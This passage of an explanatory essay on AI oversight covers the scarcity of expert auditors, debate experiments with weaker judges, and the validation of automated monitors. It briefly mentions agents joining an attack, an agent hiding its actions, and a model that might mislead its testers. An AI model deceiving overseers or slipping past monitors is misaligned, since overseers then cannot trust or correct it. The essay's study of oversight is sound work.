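Thorough audits could therefore use up much of the existing supply of independent experts within months. The companies could still easily meet the deadline by hiring an ordinary auditing firm to check whether they followed their own procedures. Such checks are useful, but they require different skills from investigating why 700 agents joined an attack.

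European regulators will need experts too. The amended Act allows the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, to appoint independent external experts and auditors. The European Union admits that technical standards and national arrangements for assessing high-risk systems are behind schedule, though this may be due as much to slow administration as to a lack of experts. The shortage is probably less severe for everyday oversight, because an insurer, for example, can train people who already know its business.

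### Can debate help less expert judges?

Another approach is to make oversight require less expertise. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that a false argument is hard to defend against an equally able opponent, so the judge can find the truth even if they couldn't work it out alone.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested this. Judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story that they couldn't read. Two copies of a strong model had read the story, and each argued for one of the answers. They could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent.

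In the experiment, people made 70 per cent fewer errors, down from 40 to 12 in every 100 answers. But these judges lacked information more than ability, and a genuine quotation can settle a question about a story in a way that it can't settle whether a new drug is safe or why an agent hid what it was doing. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate worked better than asking the judge directly when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but gave mixed results when the debaters and the judge had the same information. Both experiments used models that are now old, and a more persuasive model might be better at defending the truth or at defending a lie.

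If debate works with stronger models, an overseer will need less subject knowledge and more skill at weighing arguments. Many more people could then do the job. AI-written critiques have a similar aim, though OpenAI's reviewers found about as many bugs with CriticGPT's help as CriticGPT found alone. But someone has to check that debates between new models still lead judges to the right answers. That requires questions with known answers, and for hard subjects only experts can supply those answers.

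### Should oversight itself be automated?

One argument for automating most oversight is volume. No team of people could have read all the transcripts of the Hugging Face break-in in six days. People are also bad at watching for rare events, and an agent can do a lot of damage in the time it takes to wake an engineer. When a model is very accurate, a human checker may even make the results worse. On this view, human checking is as obsolete as telephone operators, and the money needed to preserve it would be better spent on improving automatic monitors.

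Most of this is persuasive as far as everyday checking goes. The usual reply is that someone must still validate the automated overseer, and we can estimate how much work that is. To be 95 per cent confident that an overseer misses fewer than 1 per cent of serious faults, its testers need to see it catch

ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 300 known faults without missing any.

If an expert needs four hours to devise and confirm each fault, the whole test takes 1,200 hours, compared with 130,000 hours to read the break-in transcripts once. Automation removes about 99 per cent of the human work in this example. The remaining 1 per cent is the hardest part, since the experts must devise faults like those a new model will produce. If they think only of familiar faults, the overseer can pass the test and still miss an important unfamiliar one.

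Another model could devise the faults, but it may have the same blind spots, as Rao and Callison-Burch's model judges did. It might also have a reason to mislead the testers, a possibility METR's team had to consider when they used GPT-5.6 Sol.

Weapons designers have a similar relationship with their simulations. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, write that predicting how a weapon will perform requires a highly refined understanding of what the models can and can't do, as well as experience with data from underground tests. AI overseers have an advantage because AI systems often fail in the real world, and investigators can study those failures.

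A defender of automation can answer that nobody validates human experts very thoroughly either. If models become better than people at devising faults and judging whether an overseer caught them, a human validator could make the test worse, as the insurer's clerk did with the most accurate model. The main reason to keep people involved would then be their independence, and a model from a competing company might provide some of that.

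Until then, validation could also give experts the practice they no longer get from everyday checking. Four releases a year would mean 4,800 hours of devising and confirming faults at each company, enough work for about three full-time experts. The same hours could instead keep twelve people in practice if each spent a quarter of their time on validation and the rest on other work in their subject.
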